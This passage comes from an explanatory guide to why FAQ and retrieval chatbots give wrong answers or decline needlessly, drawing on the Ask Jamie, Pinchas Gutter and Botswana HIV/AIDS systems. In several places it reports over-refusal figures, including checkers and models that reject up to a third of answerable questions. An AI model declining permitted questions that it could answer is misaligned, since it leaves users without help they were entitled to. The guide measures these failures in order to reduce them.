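Three entries raise coverage from 80% to 90%. The next fifty add only six points, and even that estimate is optimistic, because the table measures coverage of last month's questions. A question that one person asked in March may never come up again. The remaining 4% of questions are about football and will stay unanswered unless the library decides to cover it.

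Gutter's second recording added 597 clips and raised coverage by 32 percentage points, slightly more per clip than the first 1,420. The second recording was based on what visitors had asked, while the first relied largely on guesses about what they would ask. Once the team had filled the common gaps, few large ones were left. Across 4,081 utterances to the automated system, only 701 different statements were ever the best response, so most of the roughly 2,000 clips (some of them duplicates) were not needed.

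New questions still kept appearing. Gutter says in his recordings that he was born in Łódź, and two weeks after the summer sessions two people at a demonstration independently asked where in Poland that was, which nobody had asked in the sessions. Another visitor heard him describe how guards made prisoners carry heavy stones and asked why. Artstein and colleagues judged it impractical to record answers to every possible follow-up and left such questions to a fallback reply. Sneiders notes more generally that any reasonably broad topic has infinitely many possible questions.

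Adding entries can also cause errors. Suppose the staff see that "My card has run out, what now?" got a fallback reply, assume the answer is missing, and write a new entry on expired cards. The database now has two entries on renewing a card. If the library later introduces a renewal fee and someone updates only one of them, users will get different answers depending on how they phrase the question. Even a necessary entry can cause errors. "How do I renew an e-book?" is so close to E1 that some people asking about printed books may get the e-book instructions.

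Storing several versions of a question can be useful if they all lead to the same answer. Sneiders gave each FAQ one or two extra entries, and occasionally three, to match different wordings. The library could attach "My card has run out" to E2 as an alternative question, so it would have only one answer to keep up to date.

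## Retrieval errors: the right answer exists but another is returned

In a retrieval error, the database contains an entry that answers the question, but the chatbot returns a different one. For example, the library user who wanted to renew a card got instructions for renewing a book. The chatbot matched the question to the wrong entry, but both entries are accurate, so staff would not find the error by proofreading the database.

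To fix these retrieval errors, staff need to find out why the wrong entry scored higher and then change how the chatbot compares questions with entries.

### Why the wrong entry scores higher

The causes are easiest to see with word matching, because anyone can work out the scores by hand. Suppose the library compared users' words with its four stored questions, using idf weights and the cosine formula, and always returned the top entry. Words that occur in no stored question drop out. These four questions would all go wrong:

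| User's question | Entry that answers it | Entry the chatbot returns |
|---|---|---|
| How do I extend my loan? | E1, borrowed book: 0.09 | E2, library card: 0.58 |
| How do I renew a book about meeting people? | E1, borrowed book: 0.47 | E4, meeting room: 0.73 |
| renew libary crad | E2, library card: 0.27 | E1, borrowed book: 0.36 |
| How do I renew it? (after a question about a library card) | E2, library card: 0.33 | E1, borrowed book: 0.45 |

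The user's question about the loan and the library's stored questions use different words for the same thing. "Extend" and "loan" occur in no stored question, and E2 ranks first mainly because it contains "my". In one of Thuma's real examples from Botswana, a person asked whether an unborn baby was at risk of contracting HIV. The entry that answers this, "How can you get infected with HIV?", mentions infection in the womb but contains neither "unborn" nor "baby".

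The question about meeting people shares words with E4, but they have different meanings there. The user's "book" is something to read, while E4 uses the word as a verb, and "meeting" in E4 refers to a meeting room rather than to meeting people. If the search distinguished these meanings, E1 would score 0.79 and E4 only 0.16.

Spelling errors remove the words that matter most. With "library" and "card" misspelt, only "renew" can match, and it is in both E1 and E2. E1 then comes first because its other words carry less weight. Spelt correctly, the same three words would give E2 a score of 0.82 and E1 0.12. Speech recognition errors can have a similar effect. When Traum and colleagues tried recognisers for the Pinchas Gutter recordings, those from Google and Apple both turned "where is Lodz" into "where is lunch".

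If a user mentions a library card and then asks "How do I renew it?", a chatbot that searches with only the latest message leaves out the word "card". One solution is QnABot's option to have a language model write the search query, which can turn the follow-up into "How do I renew my library card?"

A search can also ignore a negation. Suppose the library had one entry called "Which items can I borrow?" and another called "Which items can't I borrow?" Some systems discard very common words before matching, and if "can" and "can't" are among them, the two questions become identical. A search can overlook a condition too. Someone who asks how to renew a card after moving house may get the ordinary renewal entry instead of the one about changes of address, because most of the question is about renewal.

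Nearly duplicate entries cause retrieval errors even when no words are lost. Tech Wire Asia's *Is it time to say goodbye to Singapore's "Ask Jamie" AI chatbots?* gives the example of a telephone customer who asks when a bill is due and is told only how much is due. An entry on the date and an entry on the amount would share their subject and most of their words. Larger databases tend to have more such pairs. In *MOH chatbot Jamie dispenses safe sex advice when asked Covid-19 questions*, How (2021) cites Jude Tan, an executive at a chatbot training company, who said that a wrong answer becomes more likely as the database of responses grows.

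Embeddings help most when different words mean the same thing, but they do not solve the other problems. The library's real chatbot uses embeddings, and it still ranked the book entry above the card entry.

### Second place or not on the list at all

When the library's user asked about a card for borrowing books, E2 came second, 0.04 behind E1. A reranker that compared the question with both entries in more detail might have put them in the right order. But a reranker can only reorder the candidates from the first search, so if that search had left out E2, the staff would have to improve it or add wording to E2.

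Recall at *k* helps to separate these cases. Among the questions that an entry answers, it is the share with a right entry in the top *k* places. For a chatbot that always returns its top entry, recall at 1 is simply its recall. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes the exact position into account. Suppose the staff test five questions and look at the first ten candidates for each:

| Question | Rank of the right entry | Reciprocal rank |
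|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 0.25 |
| E | Not in the top ten | 0 |

Recall at 1 is 40% (2/5), recall at 3 is 60% and recall at 10 is 80%. MRR is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 5 = 0.55. A perfect reranker would raise recall at 1 from 40% to 80% but no further, because it never receives the right entry for question E.

MRR alone can hide whether a search misses the right entry or ranks it too low. A search that puts the right entry first for half of all questions and misses it completely for the rest has an MRR of 0.5, and so does a search that always puts it second. In a chatbot that gives one reply, the first search would answer half of the questions correctly and the second would answer none, although a good reranker could fix all of the second search's errors.

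MRR does set limits on recall at 1. Recall at 1 is lowest, at 2 × MRR − 1, if every right entry that misses first place comes second. It is highest, equal to MRR, if every such entry is missing from the list. For the five questions above, the limits are 10% and 55%.

A correct answer ranked second can still help if the user sees it. Thuma designed the HIV/AIDS system for basic mobile phones, so it sends one entry at a time by text message. A user who replies "NO" gets the next entry. In a user study, most people would go through about two or three entries before giving up, so most would see an entry ranked second, but very few would see one ranked tenth.

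### Ask Jamie and the safe-sex advice

In early October 2021, screenshots spread online showing strange replies that Ask Jamie, the Singapore government's chatbot, had given on the health ministry's website. One user had written, "My daughter tested Covid positive. What should I do". According to Malay Mail, the chatbot replied that they should "practise safe sex" by using condoms or abstaining, at least throughout a female partner's pregnancy. When someone asked where to get a rapid antigen test, the chatbot told them where to get a polio vaccine. The ministry called the replies "misaligned" and disabled the chatbot on its site on 4 October for a system check. Ask Jamie stayed online at other agencies.

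The safe-sex reply reads like sensible advice for someone else, because it addresses a person with a pregnant partner. It may have come from an entry on an infection such as Zika, which can spread through sex and harm an unborn child.

MustShareNews guessed in *Govt Chatbot Gives Safe Sex Advice When Asked About Covid-19* that words such as "positive" and "daughter" or "son" had triggered the wrong answer. "Positive" is a plausible cause, because a stored question about another infection could easily contain it and GovTech had described Ask Jamie as proficient at identifying keywords. The words for family members are less likely to be the cause, because the chatbot gave the same reply about a son, a daughter and, as How reported, a mother.

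This was a retrieval error only if the ministry's database contained advice for people with an infected relative. RT's *Abstinence & condoms?* suggests that it did. It reports that the chatbot would "apparently" give the right advice if users phrased the question differently, which was that the patient should stay calm and wait at home or in a designated facility for transport to hospital. But RT is a Russian state broadcaster and gives no source for this claim, which does not appear in the accounts by Malay Mail, How, MustShareNews or Tech Wire Asia.

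Without it, the screenshots are equally consistent with a false match, because they show the question and the reply but not the stored entries, the other candidates or the scores. Each agency had its own version of Ask Jamie, trained on particular subjects, and the ministry referred people with Covid-19 questions to a separate government website. So the advice may never have been in the chatbot's database, although it would be odd for a health ministry to have no such entry a year and a half into the pandemic.

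Even a second screenshot with the right advice would need a date, because someone might have added the entry after the first question. In that case, the original reply would have been a false match, and rewording the question at the time would not have helped.

The New Dimensions in Testimony project kept the kind of record that is missing here. At a museum in Illinois, a guide asked Gutter's image, "Have you ever met Hitler?" The speech recogniser produced "mermaid Hitler", and the program played a clip in which Gutter asks the speaker to repeat the question. The guide then asked, "Did you ever meet Hitler?" and got a direct answer. The transcript leaves little doubt that the recognition error caused the first response, which was a needless refusal rather than a retrieval error.

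### Testing only questions that have an answer

Traum and colleagues' test of 400 utterances included only those with a suitable statement among Gutter's recordings, so none of the failures could come from a missing answer.

The program's threshold determined how often it gave a fallback reply, so the researchers reported errors at different fallback rates:

| Text given to the program | Fallback replies | Inappropriate statements | Appropriate statements |
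|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate transcripts | 20% | 14% | 66% |
| Google speech recognition | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| Either of these | 30% | 10–11% | Just under 60% |

At the same fallback rate, Google's speech recogniser, which got about 5% of words wrong, added two percentage points of error. PocketSphinx, which the team had trained on the project's own conversations, got at least 19% of words wrong and added between five and eight points, although it was better at names such as "Majdanek". Most of the inappropriate statements would have occurred even with perfect speech recognition.

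Adding more examples of how people phrase their questions reduced errors by about a third. The researchers first trained the program on the 1,546 questions that interviewers had asked during the recording sessions, then added questions from visitors and testers, for a total of almost 7,000. Gutter did not record any more answers for the larger set, so the gain came from the new wording. Errors were still falling as the researchers added the last of the data.

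In the test, the program selected an appropriate statement for 66% of the utterances that had one. The project's coverage was about 95%, so if the 400 test utterances were typical, about 63% of all utterances would get a good answer (0.95 × 0.66). About 5% would fail because no appropriate statement existed, and 32% would fail even though one did. The program's errors and needless refusals would therefore outnumber missing answers by about six to one, and a third recording session would have been a poor use of Gutter's time.

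### Repairs tested in Botswana

Thuma tested several ways to reduce retrieval errors in the HIV/AIDS system, mainly by adding past users' wording to the entries. One entry asks whether HIV/AIDS affects women differently from men, but neither its question nor its answer contains the word "gender". Past users had asked "which gender is mostly affected by the disease?" and "Is hiv/aids gender based to some extent?" Once these questions are attached to the entry, it shares the word "gender" with later questions that use it.

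Thuma took the 750 questions from Botswana that had a known answer, corrected their spelling by hand, and randomly split them ten times into 600 "past" questions, to attach to the entries, and 150 test questions. The search used BM25 and, once the entries had past questions attached, BM25F, a version that can give different weights to the stored question, the answer and the past questions.

Thuma's recall differs from the recall used for the library. Many questions had several relevant entries, and Thuma measured how many of those entries appeared in the top 20.

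| What the search compared | MRR | Recall in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| User's question with stored questions only | 0.461 | 0.381 |
| User's question with stored questions and answers | 0.497 | 0.425 |
| The same, after adding related words from websites to the user's question | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| The user's original question with entries that included 200 past questions | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| The same, with 600 past questions | 0.781 | 0.861 |
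| The same, with adjusted weights | 0.795 | 0.888 |

Past users' wording made by far the largest difference. An MRR of 0.497 means that a relevant entry came first for at most half of the test questions, while an MRR of 0.795 means that one came first for at least 59%. The first 200 past questions brought most of the improvement, so even an organisation with a small log may benefit.

Keeping repeated words also helped. When Thuma added each new word to an entry only once, the MRR with 600 past questions and equal weights was 0.697 instead of 0.781. If many people have used "infected" when looking for a particular entry, that is stronger evidence than a single use, but adding the word only once removes this difference.

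These results may be a little optimistic for new users. The 85 participants each wrote at least ten questions, and the random split could put one person's questions in both the past questions and the test set. The search could benefit from that person's phrasing. However, Thuma found that the method also worked well on other datasets.

Adding words to the user's question worked much less well. Thuma had the system search 3,648 web pages about HIV/AIDS, take ten informative words from the top three pages and add them to the question. The system then found more of the relevant entries, but the MRR fell slightly. In a preliminary trial, automatically adding synonyms from WordNet made the results significantly worse, although WordNet had helped FAQ Finder in the 1990s. Related words chosen by a program may have little to do with what the user wants. A past question is safer because a person has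 already confirmed which entry answers it.

Thuma also tried ranking by click popularity. An entry moved up if past users whose questions contained a particular word had often marked it as relevant. This improved the ranking of entries in their original form, but made results worse when the entries already included past users' wording. This is probably because both methods draw on the same evidence, so combining them counts the evidence for popular entries twice and pushes them above less popular ones that fit the question better.

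To measure the effect of spelling errors, Thuma ran the system on people's original text messages and on copies corrected by hand. The corrected messages gave significantly better results. An automatic spelling checker would probably achieve only part of this improvement, since it would miss some errors and wrongly "correct" some names and medical terms.

The library could apply the main finding without new software by adding "How do I extend my loan?" to E1 as an alternative question, once staff have checked that E1 is the right entry.

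### What newer methods change

Hirdaramani reports in *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?* that GovTech aimed to move all existing government chatbots, including Ask Jamie, to large language models by the end of 2023. But a language model that writes its replies from retrieved text still depends on the search to find the right text. If the search returns only the safe-sex entry, the model might decline to answer because the entry is irrelevant, but it cannot pass on the Covid-19 advice that the search missed.

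Embeddings handle simple rewording well. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025) reports a test that used synthetic rewordings of machine owners' inquiries to search past records for similar ones. The top result was relevant in all ten searches. But ten searches is a very small sample, and a result counted as relevant if it came from the correct set of records, which is easier than finding the one entry that answers the question. Real customers may also describe the same fault in stranger ways than the synthetic inquiries did.

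The length of the embeddings sets a more basic limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that it restricts how many different top-*k* sets of entries a search can return, whatever questions users ask.

The library's four entries can illustrate this. If each embedding had only two numbers, it would amount to a compass direction. E1 could point north, E2 east, E3 south and E4 west. The two entries closest to any question would then always be neighbours, such as E1 and E2. Only four of the six possible pairs could come up, and E1 and E3 could never be the top two. Someone who wants to renew a book and know the opening hours would therefore always get at least one wrong entry.

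Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and allow far more combinations, but Weller and colleagues built a test with very simple questions on which the best embedding models still failed. The limit matters most when a question needs several entries. A chatbot that returns one entry is less affected, because even on the flat circle each entry can come first for some question. For a small FAQ database, confusing entries and unfamiliar wording are more likely causes of error.

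Language models can also help choose the entry. In *MAFA* (2025), a system for a bank, language models receive a customer's words together with the FAQ entries and rank the five most relevant. Some of them also receive the stored answers, with instructions to consider whether each answer meets the customer's need. Processing the question and answer together may help the model account for a "not" or a condition that might be lost when their embeddings are computed separately. It also takes more computation, particularly if the list of entries is long.

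*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a cheaper method for an admissions chatbot. The chatbot stores embeddings of both the question and the answer in each FAQ entry, and ranks an entry higher when the user's question closely resembles the stored one. For broader questions, it favours ordinary web pages. Including the answers gives the search more words and ideas to match, but Thuma's experiments suggest that this does not always help. Searching the answers as well as the questions raised BM25's MRR from 0.461 to 0.497, but lowered another ranking formula's from 0.475 to 0.385.

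Newer systems such as the Argonne centre's chatbot still make retrieval errors, and a reranker does not always help, as Marcel's developers found. The library's staff can estimate how much one might help before they buy it. They need a sample of real questions, including misspelt ones and follow-ups, with the right entry marked for each. If recall at 1 is 80% and recall at 10 is 95%, reranking the top ten entries could fix up to 15% of the questions. If recall at 10 is only 82%, it could fix at most 2%, and the staff would do better to attach users' own wording to the entries.

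## When the chatbot should decline to answer

If no entry answers a question, the chatbot should give its fallback reply. In the simplest systems, the threshold alone determines whether the chatbot gives that reply. A higher threshold prevents some false matches but causes more needless refusals.

Recall and rejection measure how well a chatbot chooses between answering and declining. In the library's month of 1,000 questions, recall was 640/800 = 80% for the questions with a stored answer, and rejection was 70/200 = 35% for those without one. Neither figure means much alone, since a chatbot that declined every question would have 100% rejection and 0% recall.

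Suppose raising the threshold blocks 50 of the 640 right answers, 30 of the 100 retrieval errors and 60 of the 130 false matches. Recall falls to 590/800, or 74%, and rejection rises to 130/200, or 65%. Blocking the 30 retrieval errors changes neither figure. Those users still get no right answer, but they no longer get an irrelevant one.

### Why no threshold suits every question

The best matches for the library's five users scored 0.12 (football), 0.55 (the expired card), 0.78 (the card for borrowing books), 0.82 (Saturday's closing time) and 0.86 (the e-book). Different thresholds would give these results:

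| Threshold | Right answers | Irrelevant answers | Needless refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 (current) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The staff would need a threshold above 0.86 to stop the e-book user from getting the instructions for printed books. That would also block the correct reply about opening hours, which scores 0.82, and every other reply in the table. The e-book question scores high because it is worded almost exactly like E1's stored question, and the score does not reflect that the one different word changes the answer.

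In this example, lowering the threshold to 0.50 gives the user with the expired card the right entry and adds no irrelevant answers. In a real log, other questions would also score between 0.50 and 0.60, and some of them would have no stored answer, so the chatbot would return irrelevant entries for them.

Scores from a working system were also a weak guide to the quality of replies. In *Semi-formal Evaluation of Conversational Characters*, Artstein, Gandhe and colleagues tested Sergeant Star, a life-size virtual soldier who answered questions about the US Army at conventions. In one test, the correlation between the program's scores for replies and people's ratings of them was only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. This probably understates the value of the scores, because the test included only replies that had already passed the threshold.

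### FAQ Finder's poor rejection

Burke and colleagues introduced rejection as a measure in the 1990s because precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, added little to recall when they evaluated FAQ Finder. The system showed five results and most questions had one right answer, so precision was usually 20% if the answer was on the list and 0% if it was not, which recall already measured.

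Burke and colleagues took 241 questions from the logs of the program's use at the University of Chicago between May and December 1996, and searched the FAQ files by hand for answers. They found answers to 138 questions but not to the other 103. Recall was 67% at best. They found rejection "disappointingly low" at any threshold that kept recall useful, because the program returned irrelevant entries for most of the questions that had no answer. If they had tested only the 138 answerable questions, they would have seen the encouraging recall but not this problem.

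The WordNet-based part of the match score, used alone, had lower recall (55%) than the full system but better rejection. Burke and colleagues therefore suggested a second step that would examine the best candidates more closely and discard them all if none answered the question. This step could use slower, more careful processing because it would have only a few entries to check.

### How to read an error-return plot

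Calculating recall and rejection requires finding out which questions have a stored answer. *Error Return Plots* (Artstein, 2011) describes a graph that requires only a judgement of each reply. Its horizontal axis shows the share of all questions that get a fallback reply, and its vertical axis shows the share that get a wrong answer.

To draw the graph, the staff make the chatbot return its top entry for every question, however low the score, and mark each reply right or wrong. They then replace the replies with fallbacks one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, and plot the share of wrong answers that remain.

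For the library's five questions, the line starts at 60% because three of the top entries are wrong. It drops to 40% when the chatbot declines the football question, and stays there when it also declines the question about the expired card, because that reply was right. Two more refusals bring it to 20%, and it reaches zero only when the chatbot declines all five questions.

The line therefore falls steeply where refusals are removing wrong answers and stays level where they are removing right ones, so a good system's line drops early. Artstein gives the example of Ada and Grace, virtual guides at a science museum in Boston. Their program gave wrong answers to about 10% of test questions when it had to answer all of them, but to almost none once it could decline 20%. After researchers added training questions on other subjects, the program made more mistakes on the original questions, and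 declining more questions did not easily remove these mistakes. A library that adds new subjects to its database could see the same effect.

The plot also shows when the better of two systems depends on how often they may decline to answer. In a test of ways to process Sergeant Star's speech input, the original method made the most errors when the program had to answer everything, but it made fewer errors than most of the alternatives when 30% of replies were fallbacks. Artstein considers about one fallback reply in five acceptable in short conversations with characters like these, so systems are best compared at about that rate.

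A common alternative, the ROC curve, doesn't show how often a system is wrong overall. It plots the share of wrong answers that get past the threshold against the share of right answers that do. A system that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time can have identical ROC curves if their scores are equally poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

An error-return plot counts retrieval errors and false matches together, so it doesn't show how many there are of each. It also depends on the mix of questions. If more people ask the library about football, the line will change even though the chatbot has not. Recall and rejection are less affected by the mix because each covers only one kind of question.

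The choice of a point on the line depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a fallback reply. Suppose it is *w* times as bad, and a right answer costs nothing. If the top entry has a probability *p* of being right, returning it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*, while declining costs 1. The chatbot should decline when

*p* < 1 − 1/*w*

If a wrong answer and a fallback reply are equally bad, *w* is 1 and the chatbot should never decline. If a wrong answer is four times as bad, the chatbot should decline whenever *p* is below 75%. In the library's month, the higher threshold blocked 140 replies, of which 50 were right, so *p* for that group was 36%. Raising the threshold was worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a fallback reply. A library might think a wrong answer about opening hours is that bad, and a health service would put *w* much higher.

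The staff can estimate *p* from the log by checking what fraction of past replies with similar match scores were right, since the score itself is not an estimate of *p*.

### Can scores reveal a missing answer?

If a program could reliably recognise questions with no stored answer, staff could conclude that irrelevant replies to all the other questions came from retrieval errors. The top score alone is not enough to recognise these unanswerable questions, as the library's e-book question showed.

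Thuma tested whether more information would help, using the 957 questions from Botswana, of which 207 had no answer in the HIV/AIDS booklet. A second collection had 707 questions, 167 of them without an answer, on subjects such as railways, telephones, health and careers. Thuma trained three standard kinds of classifier (programs that learn to sort examples into groups) on three sets of features:

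- Scores and overlap: the number of entries retrieved, the five highest scores, the gaps between them, and how many of the question's words appeared in the top entries.
- Difficulty: eight measures of how hard a question should be to search for, mostly based on how common its words are in the database.
- Words: the words of the question itself.

The ranges below cover the three classifiers. "Caught" is the share of unanswerable questions that a classifier recognised as unanswerable, and "passed" is the share of answerable questions that it let through.

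| Features | HIV/AIDS: caught | HIV/AIDS: passed | Second collection: caught | Second collection: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and overlap | 0.5–12% | 94–99.9% | 44–59% | 84–94% |
| Difficulty | 25–47% | 89–97% | 31–39% | 95–98% |
| Words | 41–55% | 94–98% | 34–45% | 96–97% |
| All three | 31–50% | 92–98% | 41–55% | 91–97% |

Scores and overlap almost completely failed on the HIV/AIDS questions. Thuma attributes the difference to subject matter. All the unanswered HIV/AIDS questions were on the database's subject, while the second collection also included questions on subjects its database did not cover. Those questions, like the library's football question, share few words with any entry and get low scores. A question such as "In which year was aids discovered?" shares its main word with much of an HIV/AIDS booklet, even if no entry gives the year.

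The question's own words worked better, perhaps because some words often appear in questions the database can't answer. A classifier could learn, for example, that a medical booklet seldom answers questions about cost. But it learns what a particular database lacks, so if the health ministry adds an entry on prices, someone has to retrain it.

Overall accuracy would have hidden this failure, because the classifier that detected only 0.5% of the questions with missing answers classified 78% of all the HIV/AIDS questions correctly. A program that labeled every question answerable would have been equally accurate, since 78% of them were answerable.

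In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) found a similar pattern in SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared pairs of questions, one answerable from a passage and one not, by the share of each question's words that appeared in the passage. The answerable question had the larger share 99.3% of the time when the other question was on an unrelated subject, but 57.3% of the time when people had written the other question to suit the passage. Guessing would have given 50%.

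Thuma then tested the best classifier, which used all three sets of features, on 441 new questions from 39 people in Gaborone. It let through 312 of the 328 questions for which the search had found a relevant entry, and blocked 58 of the 113 for which the search had not. Stopping about half of the bad searches seems worth the 16 needless refusals. Some of the 113 questions may have had a suitable entry further down the results, because people had judged only the top five.

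Thuma also estimated that the probability of a user being satisfied rose from 61% to 78% with the classifier. The 78% figure overstates the benefit because it leaves out everyone whose question the classifier blocked, including the 16 who should have had an answer.

Extra examples of how people phrase a question can help a chatbot decide when to decline, as well as how to rank answers. On one specialised FAQ collection, a model that used clusters of paraphrases recognised questions the collection didn't cover better than simple thresholds or ordinary classifiers did.

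### Asking a language model whether the text is enough

A language model can carry out the closer inspection that Burke and colleagues wanted by reading the question with the retrieved text and judging whether the text contains an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

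The answer does not have to be true, because a model that is given only the question and the text cannot check whether it is. If E1 begins "For printed books only", a good checker should find it insufficient for the e-book question. If E1 tells users to log in and press Renew, the checker would probably accept it, even if the button does not work for e-books.

Joren and colleagues tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge whether a text contained enough information to answer a question. On 115 difficult cases labelled by people, its accuracy was 93%, with precision and recall both at 93.5%. These figures imply that it judged 4 of 62 sufficient texts to be insufficient (6%) and 4 of 53 insufficient texts to be sufficient (8%). A chatbot that followed these judgements would decline to answer when it had enough information, and try to answer when it did not, at similar rates.

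The checker in *S2G-RAG* (2026) was much more cautious. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it accepted 6.44% of insufficient texts but rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. That system searches again when the checker judges a text insufficient, so a wrongful rejection may only delay the answer. A chatbot that declined at once instead would needlessly refuse almost a third of the users whose answer it had already found.

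A separate check can be fast. Chen and colleagues built a scorer called RINSE that took 36.5 milliseconds per question. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a much larger model. But RINSE only produces a score, so its operator still has to choose a threshold and accept that the chatbot will sometimes answer when the passages are insufficient and sometimes decline when they are sufficient.

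A chatbot that declines whenever the text is insufficient will also withhold some correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35–62% of such cases, often from what they had learned in training and sometimes by guessing between "yes" and "no". The researchers got better results by combining the sufficiency check with the model's confidence in its answer. If a library wants every reply to be based on its own entries, its chatbot should still decline, because the staff have never checked what the model learned in training.

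### How well language models decline by themselves

Many RAG chatbots have no separate checker and rely on an instruction to decline if the retrieved text does not contain the answer. Chen and colleagues gave this instruction to 12 open models and tested each on 300 questions with sufficient text and 300 without. These five show the range:

| Model | Answered despite insufficient text | Refused despite sufficient text |
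|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Phi-4 answered two in five of the questions it should have declined, the lowest share of any model tested. SmolLM2 almost never refused a question, so it made almost no needless refusals. Despite the trade-off between answering too often and refusing too often, Qwen3-32B made fewer errors of both kinds than Qwen3-0.6B.

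Larger commercial models also had trouble declining in a test based on real business queries. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 227 cases in which the documents were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at declining, at 42.7%, and the worst model scored 6.6%. Results were only modestly better in cases with explicit instructions on how to handle gaps, and the difference was statistically significant for just two models. The comparison used different cases with and without instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of the instructions. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

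How well an instruction to decline works also depends on the type of gap. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such an instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, and reports results consistent with it. For the library, this suggests that telling the chatbot to decline would work more reliably for the football question than for the e-book question, where the instructions for printed books look like an answer.

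Systems can also decline too readily. *REMem* (2026) compares programs that answer questions about long past conversations, where some questions have no answer in the record. One program, Graphiti, declined 954 questions, including 83.6% of the unanswerable ones. Only 38.9% of its refusals were correct, so about 583 were needless. REMem, the program the paper introduces, declined 344 questions, including 56.8% of the unanswerable ones, and about 92 of its refusals were needless. A third, Mem0, declined only 90 questions, so it can have declined at most about a fifth of the unanswerable ones. Graphiti ranks first by the share of unanswerable questions declined, but that measure leaves out the hundreds of answerable questions it also declined.

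Tests of whether a chatbot declines when it should can penalise it for answering correctly. Researchers often mark one document as the source of the answer and treat the question as unanswerable if the search does not find that document. But another document may contain the same answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose. The search missed the marked document but found another that explained the enzyme involved. Under the usual rule, a correct answer based on this second document would be scored as an error and a refusal would be scored as correct.

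Kochergin and Konovalov measured how often search results still contain the answer when the document marked as containing it is missing. A language model judged that they did in 28% of such cases for the weakest of four search methods and 72% for the strongest. A language model may overestimate these figures, but a second model, which was not told which search method had produced each result, found the same trend. In another check, a small model answered 62–67% of these supposedly unanswerable questions correctly using documents from the three methods tested, and only 1% without the documents.

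The library could make the same mistake if it marked only one entry as the right answer to each test question. The staff should read what the chatbot retrieved before counting a refusal as correct.

### What a good fallback reply does

Every method produces some needless refusals, so the wording of the fallback reply matters. In *Field Testing of an Interactive Question-Answering Character*, Artstein, Gandhe and colleagues studied Sergeant Star's 3,216 replies at a convention in October 2007, of which 38.5% were fallbacks. Judges rated how well each reply suited the conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. About 80% of the fallbacks scored 2 or less, while about 81% of the other replies scored 5.

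The program picked its fallback replies at random from lines such as "Take the gum out of your mouth". These replies suited a drill sergeant but did not help the conversation recover. Trained handlers asked the questions on behalf of the audience and knew what Star could answer, so few questions were outside his subject. Most of the fallbacks were needless refusals caused by problems such as speech recognition errors. Requests to repeat the question got better ratings than the other fallbacks.

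The team rewrote the fallback lines and planned a fixed order for them. After one failure, Star would ask the user to repeat the question. After a second in a row, he would stall, and after a third he would move on and suggest a question he could answer. Because of an installation problem, the June 2008 test used the new lines in random order. The fixed order was working by the October 2008 test, which gave the team an unplanned comparison between the two.

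| Type of fallback | Example | Mean rating, June 2008 | Mean rating, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | "I didn't copy that. Could you repeat that?" | 2.21 | 3.69 |
| Stall | "Sometimes I think you're just testing me." | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Move on | "Uh, next question." | 2.16 | 2.94 |

The fixed order may have caused the improvement, but the team had also revised the judges' instructions between the two tests. The judges barely agreed about fallbacks in June (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02) and only slightly more in October (0.22). For ordinary replies, alpha was 0.84 in both tests. Requests for clarification had the highest average both times, although their lead over "move on" in June could have been due to chance.

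A request to repeat or rephrase suited Star because he usually had an answer. But in the library's month of 1,000 questions, only 60 of the 130 fallback replies were to questions the chatbot could have answered. The other 70 users would not have found an answer by rephrasing. Worse, a new wording might push an irrelevant entry over the threshold and turn a correct refusal into a false match.

The library's chatbot could instead suggest a stored question that scores just below the threshold. When someone writes "My card has run out, what now?", it could ask, "Do you want to know how to renew your library card?" The user can then say yes without having to guess which words the database uses. If the user says no, or nothing scores close to the threshold, the chatbot should offer to pass the question to a member of staff. Thuma designed the HIV/AIDS system to alert a human manager when it detects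 a missing answer and to tell the user to expect a reply.

If the database covers only part of a question, the chatbot should answer that part and say which part it can't answer. Someone who asks a library's chatbot about Saturday's closing time and parking should get the closing time, followed by "I don't have an answer about parking, but the front desk can tell you." This tells the user where to ask, and it is clearer than "There is no information about parking", which could sound as if the library had no car park.

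## When the right entry still produces a bad answer

A chatbot can retrieve the right entry and still reply badly. Sometimes the entry's answer is outdated, vague, incomplete or wrong, and staff need to edit it. In a RAG system, the language model may also fail to use a sound entry, distort it or add to it. This is a generation failure, and editing the entry will usually not fix it.

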